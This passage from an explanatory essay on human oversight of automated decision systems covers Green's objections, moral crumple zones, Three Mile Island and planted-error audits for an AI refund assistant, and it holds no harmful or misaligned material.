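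Green's second objection concerns blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators were careless, but holds the people who chose and sold the system more responsible.

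*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

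The people in such jobs may not feel responsible themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with its crash than those who had a choice.

The shop could create a moral crumple zone too. If the owner leaves the returned items out of the prompt and then blames the employee for approving a $40 refund on a $14 mug, she is blaming the employee for her own design. The audit results would make this harder, since they show that the employee missed six out of ten such errors because the same information was missing. The owner could also misuse the audit by disciplining an employee over a handful of misses.

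Sterz and colleagues reply that we should define what makes human oversight effective before dismissing it. They cite cases where people did catch a system's errors. Green acknowledges one of these cases, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and he says that whether oversight can be improved is an open empirical question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives another reason to keep people involved. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so tests before launch will miss some failures, and someone has to watch the agent while it works.

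Airport screening is perhaps the best practical answer to Green's first objection, because the airport measured its screeners' performance instead of assuming it. This kind of test works only where someone knows the right answer. An auditor can put a gun in an X-ray image or a wrong amount in a refund to see whether the reviewer catches it. Judges' oversight of risk scores is much harder to check, because no one knows in advance whether a defendant will commit another crime.

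Some of Green's objections would remain even with better reviewers. He argues that some systems, such as facial recognition for police, would be unjust even if they made no mistakes, and that good oversight would only make them easier to defend.

Green would still have people involved in decisions, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they use it. A shop owner doesn't need public approval to automate refunds, but she could also test the oversight before relying on it. She would run the planted-error audit while the assistant can only propose refunds, and let it pay them only once the employee's catch rate meets her target.
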